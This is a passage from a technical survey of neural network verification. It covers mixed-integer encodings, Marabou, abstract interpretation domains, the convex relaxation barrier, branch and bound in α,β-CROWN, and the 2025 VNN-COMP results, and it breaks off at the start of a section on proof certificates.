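Gurobi can also handle ReLUs exactly, through a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable unit an extra variable a, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. The ReLU then becomes:

r ≥ 0

r ≥ h

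r ≤ u·a

r ≤ h − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force r = h. If a = 0, the first and third force r = 0. This is called a "big-M" encoding because M is the traditional name for a constant large enough to make an inequality redundant, as u and −l do here. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the four inequalities reduce to Planet's triangle, so a solver that first ignores the whole-number condition starts with the same approximation.

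The size of the constants affects this first approximation. Katz and colleagues used one very large M for all units when they tested Gurobi. If M is 1,000, h is 0 and a may be a fraction, r can be as high as 500, whereas with the toy network's own bounds it can be at most 1. Gurobi failed whenever it had to split, but because the encoding constrained it so loosely, that result is weaker evidence against mixed-integer solvers in general than it seems.

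Tjeng and colleagues put much of their effort into finding good bounds before the main search. They start with fast interval arithmetic and solve linear programs only where a tighter bound could still help. Stable units need no extra variable. On one digit classifier, trained to be robust, their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average, and at least half the images needed no search. When they computed the bounds for all possible images rather than only those near the image being checked, the average rose to 58 seconds.

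"Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming" presented a verifier that was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that alters a network's answer. It also handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. That size is hard to compare with the 300 units of ACAS Xu, because small changes to an image leave a large fraction of units stable (always active or always inactive), while the ACAS Xu properties cover much larger regions. The result still weakens the case for a specialised solver, because a general mixed-integer solver could verify the networks given tight bounds computed beforehand from their structure.

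### What Marabou kept and dropped

Reluplex developed into Marabou, which began as a complete rewrite of the same procedure. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that still follows the DPLL(T) scheme, splits on ReLUs and has its own simplex engine. Its search procedure is sound and complete by design. By default, however, it no longer repairs ReLU pairs one at a time. A method called DeepSoI adds up how far each pair is from satisfying the ReLU function and tries to reduce the total to zero. This total also helps decide which unit to split on next.

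The larger change is that Marabou now uses the network's layer structure, which is not explicit in a plain formula. At each new search state, it propagates bounds through the layers and passes the tighter ones to the solver. Users can also skip the SMT search and give the whole problem to Gurobi after Marabou computes the bounds. As of 2024, Marabou still lacked full clause learning, which is standard in modern SAT solvers.

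Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries. Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263, and median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. The comparison covers many changes at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better bounds rather than better engineering. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) lists nine current tools, including Marabou, that use some form of bound propagation, either alone or within a search over cases.

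Marabou's origins in SMT remain useful for queries that do not fit the standard form of one network with one precondition and one postcondition. Users can add arbitrary linear constraints, including constraints on hidden units or between several networks. Wu and colleagues describe how researchers checked whether a user of Decima, a network that schedules computing jobs, could get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needed. Marabou proved that this was impossible for most of the job profiles they examined and found violations for some of the others.

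## Did abstract interpretation carry over to neural networks?

Abstract interpretation carried over almost unchanged. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it for programs in 1977, and the bound propagation in Marabou and many other network verifiers is a form of it. Researchers had to design new abstract domains for networks, but designing domains for new kinds of programs has always been part of the method. As with programs, the analysis is sound but incomplete, and researchers have now proved limits on how precise it can be for networks in some cases.

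### How it works on a program

Abstract interpretation keeps, at each point in a program, a shape that encloses every value the variables could have there. The abstract domain determines which shapes are available. The simplest domain is intervals, which give each variable a lower and an upper bound. For each operation, a rule called a transformer turns the shape before the operation into a shape after it. A transformer is sound if applying the operation to any value in the first shape gives a value in the second. If all the transformers are sound, the final shape encloses every possible result.

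Take the three-line program from the first section, which puts the larger of a and b into m, and suppose that a and b both lie between 0 and 10. With intervals, d = a − b lies between −10 and 10. The "if" creates two paths: on one, d is negative and becomes 0, and on the other it stays between 0 and 10. The analysis merges the paths with a join, a shape that contains both, so d lies between 0 and 10. The last line adds b, which puts m between 0 and 20. This range is correct but too wide to prove that m is at most 10.

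Intervals cannot record that d can be 10 only if b is 0. A domain of polyhedra can, because it stores linear inequalities between variables. On the first path b + d equals b, and on the second it equals a, so b + d ≤ 10 on both paths and the join keeps that inequality. The last line then gives m ≤ 10. Polyhedra take much more computation than intervals, so choosing a domain means trading off precision against computation.

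Loops require another technique, called widening. Suppose a program sets n to 0 and adds 1 whenever a message arrives. Joining the values from successive rounds gives 0 to 1, then 0 to 2, and so on without end. When a bound keeps growing, widening sets it to infinity, which here gives n ≥ 0. Another round produces no value outside this range, so the analysis has reached a fixpoint, and n ≥ 0 holds after any number of rounds. Widening makes the analysis terminate but loses precision.

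### Three domains for networks

A feedforward network has no unbounded loops, so the analysis passes through each layer once and needs neither widening nor a fixpoint. Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, call this case conceptually straightforward. The difficulty is keeping the bounds precise, because every unstable ReLU acts like an "if" followed by a join, and there may be many thousands of them. Loose bounds in one layer also make more units in the next layer count as unstable, which loosens the bounds further.

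AI2, a verifier that Timon Gehr and colleagues presented in 2018, brought intervals and zonotopes from program analysis to neural networks. With intervals, if the inputs of a layer Av + b lie in a box with centre c and radius r (one entry per input), the outputs lie in a box with centre Ac + b and radius |A|r, where |A| is A with every weight replaced by its absolute value. Applying ReLU to both ends of each interval gives the interval for its output. In the toy network, c is 0 and r is 1 for both inputs, so h1 and h2 each lie between −2 and 2, the ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. But y cannot reach 4, because h1 and h2 would both have to be 2, and their sum, 2·x1, is at most 2.

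A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of error terms, each between −1 and 1. Different values can share error terms, which preserves linear relations between them. If x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, then h1 = e1 + e2 and h2 = e1 − e2 exactly. For an unstable ReLU, the usual transformer encloses the graph between two parallel lines and adds a new error term for the gap between them. In the toy network this gives:

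ReLU(h1) = h1/2 + 1/2 + e3/2

ReLU(h2) = h2/2 + 1/2 + e4/2

y = e1 + 1 + e3/2 + e4/2

The upper bound on y is now 3. The lower bound is −1, which is worse than the 0 that intervals give.

The third domain bounds each value from above and below by linear expressions in the network's inputs. It appeared in CROWN (2018), which came from optimisation, and again in DeepPoly (2019), which came from abstract interpretation. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes the two as mathematically identical.

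For an unstable unit whose input h lies between l and u, the upper bound is the sloping side of Planet's triangle, u·(h − l) / (u − l). This line joins the ends of the ReLU graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and the graph never rises above it between those points because ReLU is convex. The lower bound can be any line λh with λ between 0 and 1, since λh is at most h when h is positive and at most 0 when h is negative.

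The analysis finds an upper bound on the output by working backwards. It replaces each unit with its upper line if the unit's coefficient is positive and its lower line if negative, until only the network's inputs remain. In the toy network, both units have coefficient 1, so the analysis adds their upper lines and gets the same bound as Planet's approximation, y ≤ x1 + 2 and therefore y ≤ 3.

The table compares the three domains. Müller and colleagues give the costs, for L layers of p units each.

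| Domain | Bounds on y in the toy network | Cost grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | L·p² |
| Zonotopes | −1 to 3 | L²·p³ |
| Linear bounds, with λ = 0 | 0 to 3 | L²·p³ |
| True range | 0 to 2 | |

None of the three proves y ≤ 2.5.

Later work made λ adjustable. LeCates and Wu describe α-CROWN, which starts from CROWN's slopes and improves them by gradient descent, separately for the lower and upper bounds on the output. Any slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so the search cannot make the bounds wrong. But it can't improve the upper bound on the toy network, because that bound uses only the fixed upper lines.

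The best current tools rely on these domains. According to LeCates and Wu, α-CROWN underlies the top two tools in both the 2024 and 2025 competitions. Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT and CORA, which placed third and fourth in 2025, use zonotopes. All four tools also split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose.

### The single-unit barrier

Better lines would not have helped with the toy network. For h between l and u, Planet's triangle is the smallest convex shape containing the ReLU graph. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both h1 and h2 equal 1, and the triangles allow each unit to output 1.5, which makes y = 3. Any method that encloses each unit in its own convex shape using only these bounds must therefore allow y = 3. Planet did better in the previous section because it also used the negated property to tighten the bounds on h1 and h2.

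Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that this limit applies to all methods that relax each nonlinear layer separately, given a lower and an upper bound for each unit's input. These methods, which include AI2, DeepPoly and CROWN, can do no better than the tightest such relaxation. Some researchers had instead worked with the dual, a second optimisation problem whose solutions bound those of the first. Salman and colleagues proved that this approach has the same limit, even for the dual of the exact, unrelaxed problem. Their proof assumes a convex set of inputs, bounding functions of limited slope, and activation functions that act on separate inputs, such as ReLU, sigmoid, or max pooling over windows that do not overlap.

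The theorem leaves open how far the limit is from the truth, so they measured the gap. Computing the tightest relaxation required solving linear programs for every unit, and the experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows some results for a handwritten-digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units. The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either as given or after some allowed change. A mixed-integer solver computed it with a one-hour timeout, and a range means that the solver ran out of time on some images. The last two columns give each relaxation's upper bound on the robust error.

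| Training | Allowed change | Ordinary test error | Robust error | Tightest single-unit relaxation | Fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 2.05% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 3.33% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For verifiability | 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
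| For verifiability | 0.2 | 15.72% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
| For verifiability | 0.4 | 67.97% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 87.89% |

For the ordinary network and a change of 0.02, even the tightest relaxation gives an upper bound on robust error that is nearly twice the highest value the error could have. Faster or cleverer single-unit methods could therefore close only part of the gap. The gap is much smaller for networks trained to be verifiable.

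### Relaxing several units together

An analysis can get past this barrier by keeping relations between units, as polyhedra did for the program. In the toy network, h1, h2 and h1 + h2 are all at most 2. The sum of the two ReLU outputs always equals h1, h2, h1 + h2 or 0, so a joint relaxation of both units can include the inequality ReLU(h1) + ReLU(h2) ≤ 2. This proves y ≤ 2, the exact maximum.

The same is true of the maximum of two numbers, the function that the three-line program computes. Baader and colleagues proved that no ReLU network for this function, whatever its weights, gets exact bounds on every input box from a single-unit relaxation. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, work through the network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) with both inputs between 0 and 1. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5.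 A relaxation that also takes x2 into account yields ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which gives the exact bound of 1. That inequality is the program's b + d ≤ 10 with 1 in place of 10.

An analysis can also keep some of these relations while relaxing one unit at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does this by considering all of a unit's inputs jointly, instead of only their weighted sum h. In its experiments, a fast algorithm based on this idea verified more than the strongest possible method within the barrier.

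Joint relaxations have limits too. Mao and colleagues give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1, whose first layer computes:

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. If u1 and u2 are both positive, they add up to −2·x1 − 1, which is at most 1, so they can't both be 1. The smallest possible output is 1. But (u1, u2) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2), and any convex shape that contains both points also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output would be 0. An analysis that encloses each layer's possible values in a convex shape therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0, however many units it treats together.

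Larger output weights can make this error arbitrarily large. Relaxing several layers at once doesn't remove the problem in general. For any fixed fraction less than one, Mao and colleagues insert layers that pass their input on unchanged to build a network that defeats an analysis relaxing that fraction of the layers at once. They checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. They conclude that a complete verifier needs something besides convex relaxation, such as splitting into cases.

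### Training a network so that the analysis succeeds

How well the analysis works depends on the weights as well as on the function they compute. Suppose we add one unit to the end of the toy network:

z = 2 − ReLU(2 − y)

Since y never exceeds 2, z always equals y. Interval analysis bounds y between 0 and 4, so it bounds 2 − y between −2 and 2, and both ReLU(2 − y) and z between 0 and 2. Intervals, the least precise domain, now give exact bounds for a function on which the other domains failed.

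Mao and colleagues use this kind of clipping to prove that any ReLU network can be rewritten so that a joint relaxation is exact on a given input region. They note that the method is impractical because it requires knowing the exact bounds in advance. They contrast the result with the impossibility proof for single-unit relaxations. The contrast is weaker than it looks because that proof concerns exact bounds on every input box, and on one fixed region clipping works for intervals too.

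A practical alternative is to train the network so that its bounds are tight. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures the network's errors on a set of examples. Training with interval bound propagation replaces each example with a box of nearby inputs, computes bounds on the output of each layer in turn, and calculates the loss for the worst final output those bounds allow. Gradient descent can then adjust the weights to reduce this loss.

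Ordinary program verification has no counterpart to training a network so that it can be verified. Programmers sometimes restructure code by hand to help a verifier, but they must preserve what the code is meant to do. A network's exact function is usually not specified in advance, so training can change it until the proof succeeds.

Training a network to be verifiable reduces its accuracy. In the table above, the ordinary network misclassified 2.05% of test images. Training with a linear relaxation raised the error to 4.09% for changes of up to 0.1 and to 15.72% for changes of up to 0.2. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the best method at the time classified 60.5% of test images correctly with a proof of robustness, while ordinary networks reached over 95% accuracy.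 This comparison overstates the loss of ordinary accuracy, because the 60.5% excludes images classified correctly but without a proof. Still, Baader and colleagues wrote in 2023 that interval training severely reduces standard accuracy, although all the leading methods were based on it.

Surprisingly, tighter relaxations often give worse results in training. The explanation Baader and colleagues cite from earlier work is that the loss must change continuously with the weights and must not be too sensitive to them, and only intervals met both conditions among the relaxations studied.

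Mirman and colleagues looked for a more basic reason for the gap. They considered three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, where the network's output should be negative, positive and negative. The output should keep the same sign throughout every interval of radius less than 1 around each point. A small network can satisfy this, but interval analysis cannot prove it for all these radii on any ReLU network, however large. The output has to be 0 at both −1 and 1, and they show that the computed bounds must then include 0 for some smaller interval strictly between −1 and 1.

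For networks with one hidden layer, they proved a limit that also applies to smaller radii. The points are again 2 apart, and the network must output exactly 1 and −1 at alternating points. For a radius of α, the analysis must fail once there are 2/α + 5 points (rounded up), which is nine points for a radius of 0.5.

The three-point result depends on radii that come arbitrarily close to 1. Baader and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates the function as closely as desired and has interval bounds equally close to the true bounds. So a suitable network exists for any fixed radius below 1. The theorem doesn't show that training can find this network, or that it would be small enough to use. The impossibility results therefore explain less of the gap on real images than Mirman and colleagues suggest, and the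 difficulty of training may explain more.

### Equilibrium networks

Fixpoints return in equilibrium networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly until its output stops changing. Müller and colleagues study a type that always has exactly one such final state for each input. In their example, the state s has two components and each step computes:

new s1 = ReLU(0.5·s1 − 0.1·s2 + 0.1·x1 + 0.1·x2)

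new s2 = ReLU(0.1·s1 + 0.5·s2 − 0.1·x1 + 0.1·x2)

For x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.5, the state settles at about (0.123, 0.085). The network assigns class 1 because s1 − s2 is positive.

The usual treatment of loops works poorly here because it joins the states from successive rounds. The result therefore includes intermediate states, although only the final state affects the answer. When Müller and colleagues allowed each input to change by up to 0.05, this analysis could not rule out a negative s1 − s2, even though all the inputs in that region belong to class 1.

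The method applies the layer's transformer repeatedly, without joins, until the new shape fits inside the previous one. No real run that starts inside the new shape can then leave it. Since every run converges to the unique final state for its input, the shape must contain all the final states. Applying the transformer further tightens the shape, and in the example this was enough to prove that the output is class 1.

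The method has to check repeatedly whether one shape contains another, which takes a great deal of computation for zonotopes with many dimensions. Müller and colleagues therefore designed a restricted kind of zonotope with a faster, approximate check that is still sound. They report that their tool, Craft, was about 100 times faster than earlier verifiers for these networks, handled networks about ten times larger and achieved 25% higher certified accuracy. The proof relies on convergence to a unique final state, which not all equilibrium networks guarantee.

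## Why did numerical optimisation overtake logical solvers?

A logical solver decides whether a formula has a solution, whereas numerical optimisation looks for the largest or smallest value a function can take. Optimisation is now the leading approach to network verification, mainly because it uses a network's layers to compute bounds quickly and can run many of these computations at once on graphics processors (GPUs). Its basic procedure, branch and bound, searches as it did in older optimisation software, but researchers replaced most of the methods for computing bounds. Logical solvers are now less used as standalone tools, though newer tools still use much of their search method.

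### Branch and bound

Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published branch and bound in 1960 for linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. To check whether y ≤ 2.5 with this method, a verifier starts with a list containing only the whole query. It takes a subproblem from the list and computes an upper bound on y. If the bound is at most 2.5, the subproblem contains no counterexample and the verifier discards it. Otherwise it tries some inputs, and stops if one of them gives y > 2.5. If none does, it splits the subproblem in two and adds both parts to the list. If the list becomes empty, the property holds.

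On the toy network, with the linear bounds from the previous section for every undecided unit, the search runs as follows:

| Subproblem | Upper bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| nothing decided | x1 + 2, at most 3 | split on h1 |
| h1 inactive | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, at most 2 | discard |
| h1 active | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, at most 3 | split on h2 |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | x1 + x2, at most 2 | discard |
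| h1 active, h2 active | 2·x1, at most 2 | discard |

The verifier computes five bounds, and the search tree has three leaves (subproblems it does not split further). Checking every activation pattern would have taken four cases. The tree has one fewer because the bound in the second row is good enough without deciding h2. With 300 units, one such bound near the top of the tree can remove the need to check an enormous number of patterns.

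A verifier can also split the inputs. If it halves the range of x1, the bound is about 1.33 for the negative half and 2.67 for the positive half. Splitting the positive half again gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4. This completes the proof, also with five bounds. Splitting inputs suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. In an image with thousands of pixels, halving the range of one pixel usually changes the bound very little.

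### Older verifiers as special cases

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues argued in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) that the SMT-based verifiers were already doing branch and bound. Branch-and-bound methods differ in how they choose the next subproblem, split it and compute the bounds, and Reluplex and Planet are two such methods.

Reluplex splits on the units it has had to repair most often. To bound a subproblem, it drops the ReLU conditions on undecided units and keeps only the inequalities r ≥ 0, r ≥ h and r ≤ u. These are weaker than Planet's triangle, and on the toy network they allow y to reach 4 rather than 3. The repairs also serve as a search for a counterexample, though they may not find one. Planet splits on units too, but has no rule for choosing among them. It also has no quick search for counterexamples, so it reports one only after deciding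 every unit.

Mixed-integer solvers are a more direct example of branch and bound, because they run it internally. They first let the variable that marks whether a unit is active take any value between 0 and 1, then fix it at 0 or 1 in separate subproblems. Bunel and colleagues (2019) start from this formulation and derive a family of verifiers.

The SMT tools Reluplex and Planet, however, both analyse conflicts, so one failed combination of choices can rule out others elsewhere in the search. Basic branch and bound does not use information from one discarded subproblem in another.

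The common framework made it easier to see what to improve. Planet builds its linear approximation of the network once, at the start. Bunel and colleagues rebuilt it for each subproblem, because a smaller set of inputs gives every unit a narrower range and so a tighter triangular approximation. They also tried a better splitting rule in their tool BaBSB, which computes quick, rough bounds for both halves of each possible input split, then chooses the split with the best bounds.

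The comparison ran the tools on 188 ACAS Xu properties, using one processor core. BaBSB solved 98.40% within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.26% within two hours. BaBSB reached Reluplex's final success rate in about a hundredth of the time. Its splitting rule produced roughly a tenth as many subproblems as always halving the widest input range. Whether a tool split inputs or units made little difference in itself. BaBSB's advantage disappeared on the shallower vehicle-collision network that Ehlers had used, where most tools solved everything in about ten seconds, and Reluplex, Planet and a mixed-integer solver were especially fast.

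Bunel and colleagues later developed a strategy for image networks that chooses which ReLU to split on, and reported success on convolutional networks with many inputs, where earlier methods had often failed.

### How α,β-CROWN computes its bounds

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with the linear bound propagation of CROWN. The α in its name stands for the adjustable slopes from the previous section, which matter on the toy network if we want a lower bound on y. With slopes α1 and α2 for the two units, bound propagation gives:

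y ≥ α1·(x1 + x2) + α2·(x1 − x2)

The smallest value of the right-hand side is −2 times the larger slope. If both slopes are 1, the bound is −2, and if both are 0, it is 0, which is exact. In a large network the best slopes are not obvious. LeCates and Wu describe a search by gradient descent in which each step repeats the backward pass through the layers with the current slopes, then adjusts them to improve the bound. The tool can optimise the bounds on hidden units at the same time, which leaves fewer units unstable and makes the remaining triangles smaller.

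The β stands for multipliers that account for splits. Suppose the search has made h1 active. The first unit then outputs exactly h1, and if we use 0 as the lower bound for the second, we get y ≥ x1 + x2. The right-hand side can be as low as −2, at x1 = x2 = −1, but h1 is negative there, so that input is outside the subproblem. The bound includes the split's effect on the unit's output but leaves out the condition h1 ≥ 0. Changing the second unit's slope doesn't help, and neither does splitting on h2, since both resulting cases still give −2.

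To bring the condition back, the tool subtracts a multiple of it. Since h1 is not negative in this subproblem, the following holds for any β of 0 or more:

y ≥ (x1 + x2) − β·h1 = (1 − β)·(x1 + x2)

With β = 1 the bound becomes 0. β is a Lagrange multiplier, and gradient descent can adjust it together with the slopes. Without such multipliers, a verifier that uses bound propagation alone could split on every unit in the network and still fail to prove a true property, as the example shows.

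α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, another technique from integer programming. A cutting plane is an inequality that every real run of the network satisfies but that some points in the relaxation violate. The joint inequality from the previous section, ReLU(h1) + ReLU(h2) ≤ 2, is an example. According to the developers' description, which Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, the tool has two methods for using such cuts, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, and a further extension that splits on functions other than ReLU. For smaller networks, it can compute tight bounds and then pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver.

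The 2025 version added a technique that Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-and-Verify*, call linear constraint-driven clipping. It uses linear inequalities that the verifier already has to cut away irrelevant inputs and tighten the bounds on hidden units. The toy network shows the idea. The first bound was y ≤ x1 + 2, so a counterexample with y > 2.5 would need x1 > 0.5, and the verifier can ignore every other input. With x1 between 0.5 and 1, both h1 and h2 lie between −0.5 and 2, and the upper lines now give:

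y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

This proves the property with two bounds and no splits. Planet used the negated property similarly, but clipping needs no general linear-programming solver. Zhou and colleagues report that clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96% in the best cases. For networks that certify a controller's stability, the developers report savings of more than 50% in problem size and running time in their competition entry.

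### Many rough bounds or a few exact ones?

A verifier only needs a bound tight enough to prove the property on each subproblem. If a value must stay below 2.5, a rough upper bound of 2.4 proves this as well as the exact maximum of 2. When a rough bound fails, the verifier can split the subproblem into two smaller ones, where the bounds are usually tighter.

However, if rough bounds need k more levels of splitting along every path, the tree has about 2^k times as many subproblems. Rough bounds then save time only if each takes less than 1/2^k as long to compute as an exact bound. Computing them a thousand times faster would make up for about ten extra levels.

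GPUs can greatly speed up bound propagation because it consists mostly of matrix multiplications and all subproblems use the same weights. The subproblems differ only in their input ranges, the units already decided, and the values of the slopes and multipliers, so a GPU can process thousands of them together. Simplex is much harder to run in bulk because each pivot depends on the one before, and different subproblems need different sequences of pivots. Gradient descent also has the advantage that every intermediate setting of the slopes and multipliers gives a valid bound, so the tool can stop as soon as the bound is good enough.

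In the early experiments, though, the bounds that took longest to compute gave the best results, because they greatly reduced the number of subproblems. When Bunel and colleagues tested 20 ACAS Xu properties, BaBSB performed best despite averaging 1.81 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.30 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet. All these tools ran on a single core, where computing a thousand quick bounds takes a thousand times as long as computing one.

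The advantage of rough bounds depends on the hardware and on how rough they are. Even the leading tools do extra computation on each subproblem, using adjustable slopes, multipliers, cuts and clipping to keep the search tree small. They avoid exact linear programming for most of the search but recover much of its precision with methods that a GPU can run in parallel. Measuring the effect of the bounds alone would require running the same search with rough and exact bounds on the same networks. Competition results can't isolate this effect, because the entrants differ in many other respects.

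### The 2025 competition

VNN-COMP 2025 had 16 benchmarks in its regular track. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others a proportional share, so the maximum was 1,600. Kaulen and colleagues report these results:

| Tool | Main approach | GPU machine | Score | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | branch and bound with linear bounds | yes | 1,566.9 | 2,575 |
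| NeuralSAT | clause learning with linear bounds | yes | 1,430.2 | 2,437 |
| PyRAT | branch and bound with zonotopes | no | 1,228.4 | 2,092 |
| CORA | branch and bound with zonotopes | yes | 987.2 | 1,872 |
| NNV | reachability analysis | yes | 796.4 | 1,101 |
| nnenum | reachability analysis with linear programs | no | 740.3 | 1,596 |
| SobolBox | sampling, unsound | no | 593.3 | 1,439 |

The regular track contained about 2,700 queries, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved roughly 95% of them. The number of solved queries is a poor measure by itself, because 1,080 of them came from a single benchmark of small sentence classifiers with 128 hidden units each. Nearly all the points α,β-CROWN dropped were on one image benchmark, where NNV scored higher, but NNV's lead disappeared when the organisers allowed for small rounding differences in counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues list α,β-CROWN as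 the winner of every round from 2021 to 2025.

The organisers concluded that the best tools seem to be converging on GPU-based linear bound propagation within branch and bound. PyRAT is a partial exception, since it came third on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. Linear programs still work well on small networks. nnenum solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries, as did the top two tools, and on several of them it took under two seconds, while α,β-CROWN took about eight, mostly to start up. nnenum did worse on larger networks, solving 13% of the queries on one benchmark of image classifiers with up to 1.1 million parameters, compared with 85% for α,β-CROWN.

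### Why the number of parameters misleads

The networks in the two tracks of the 2025 competition range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Larger networks take more computation per bound, but the results do not get steadily worse with size:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
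| Networks for databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

VGGNet16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger of the vision transformers, yet the tool solved every query about VGGNet16 and fewer than two thirds of those about the transformers. The properties being checked explain part of the difference. Some VGGNet16 queries let only one pixel change, which leaves most units stable. The lattice networks have only two inputs, and most of their weights are zero.

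The selection of queries also matters. To leave only hard queries for the transformers, the α,β-CROWN team removed every query that a basic CROWN-like method could prove easily and every one for which a standard attack found a counterexample. The team filtered the CIFAR-100 queries in a similar way for the same reason, but kept some with known counterexamples. Transformers also contain functions such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and is harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU.

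Another benchmark uses ReluSplitter, a program that makes a network harder to verify by increasing its number of unstable units without changing its outputs. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the queries and PyRAT solved 35%. None of these networks has more than 625,000 parameters.

The difficulty of verifying a property also depends heavily on the margin by which it holds. Bunel and colleagues started with a network of ten inputs and four layers of 25 units, and varied one feature at a time. More inputs and wider layers made verification slower. Properties that held or failed by a wide margin were much easier to settle than those with a narrow margin. The trend was similar for all the tools they tested. In the toy network, likewise, the first bound of 3 would have been enough to prove y ≤ 3 without any split.

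### Clause learning returns

NeuralSAT, the runner-up, belongs to the SMT tradition. Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen built it on DPLL(T) and included conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). When a combination of choices fails, a CDCL solver identifies which choices were responsible and records a clause that forbids those choices together for the rest of the search.

In the toy query, the solver looks for an input with y > 2.5. When it makes h1 inactive, the bound is 2, which is a contradiction, so it learns its first clause: "h1 is active". The other two leaves of the search tree give it two more:

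- h1 is inactive or h2 is active
- h1 is inactive or h2 is inactive

No choice for h1 and h2 satisfies all three clauses, so the property holds. Learning the clauses doesn't shorten this search, because it is over by the time they are all learned. But suppose the network also has a unit h3 that does not affect y, and the search splits on it first. Plain branch and bound would compute one bound before the split and the same five bounds in each half, for a total of 11. A solver that learns clauses would learn the three above in the first half. Because none of them contains h3, they also rule out the second half, and the total is six bounds.

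In real networks, a numerical bound tends to depend a little on every choice the solver has made so far. If a learned clause has to list all those choices, it rules out only the branch the solver has just closed. Clause learning is therefore worthwhile only when the solver can show that a few of the choices were enough to cause the contradiction. The verifier DeepCDCL uses clause learning, and proof-driven clause learning derives its clauses from proofs that a branch contains no counterexample.

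The competition results are weak evidence of how much clause learning adds. LeCates and Wu point out that NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN use the same software library for bound propagation, which makes them unusually comparable. But α,β-CROWN also has cutting planes and clipping, and NeuralSAT's developers do no tuning for individual benchmarks, so the gap between the scores reflects several differences. NeuralSAT, α,β-CROWN and CORA were the only tools to solve all the logical formulas in SAT ReLU, where clause learning might be expected to help most, but CORA's developers describe no clause learning in their entry. The formulas may be too easy to separate the tools.

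### Displaced or absorbed?

Logical solvers were displaced in one respect, their arithmetic. Neither of the top two tools does its arithmetic mainly with simplex, and neither uses the exact arithmetic of traditional SMT solvers. A general-purpose solver given a network as a plain formula is no longer competitive.

In most other respects, newer tools adopted the logical method. DPLL(T) has always let developers change the arithmetic procedure while keeping the search, and NeuralSAT does this by replacing simplex with α-CROWN. This change brought it within 9% of the winning score.

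The same ideas also reached α,β-CROWN through work on optimisation. BICCOS derives cutting planes from branches the search has already ruled out, which is very close to learning a clause. In the mixed-integer encoding of the toy network, ruling out the branch where h1 is inactive (a1 = 0) gives the cut a1 ≥ 1, which is the clause "h1 is active" written as an inequality.

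## Can a network verifier's answer be trusted and checked?

Proof certificates let a separate program check a verifier's "proved" answer for ReLU networks of up to a few thousand units. They support few activation functions, and the checker either needs very large proofs or relies on another complex solver. Most of these proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the code that runs a network rounds its results.

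A user can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a "proved" answer comes with no such evidence, and verifiers are complicated programs. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) says they have more than 20,000 lines of code and cites several reports of verifiers declaring unsafe networks safe.

### How solvers prove that no solution exists

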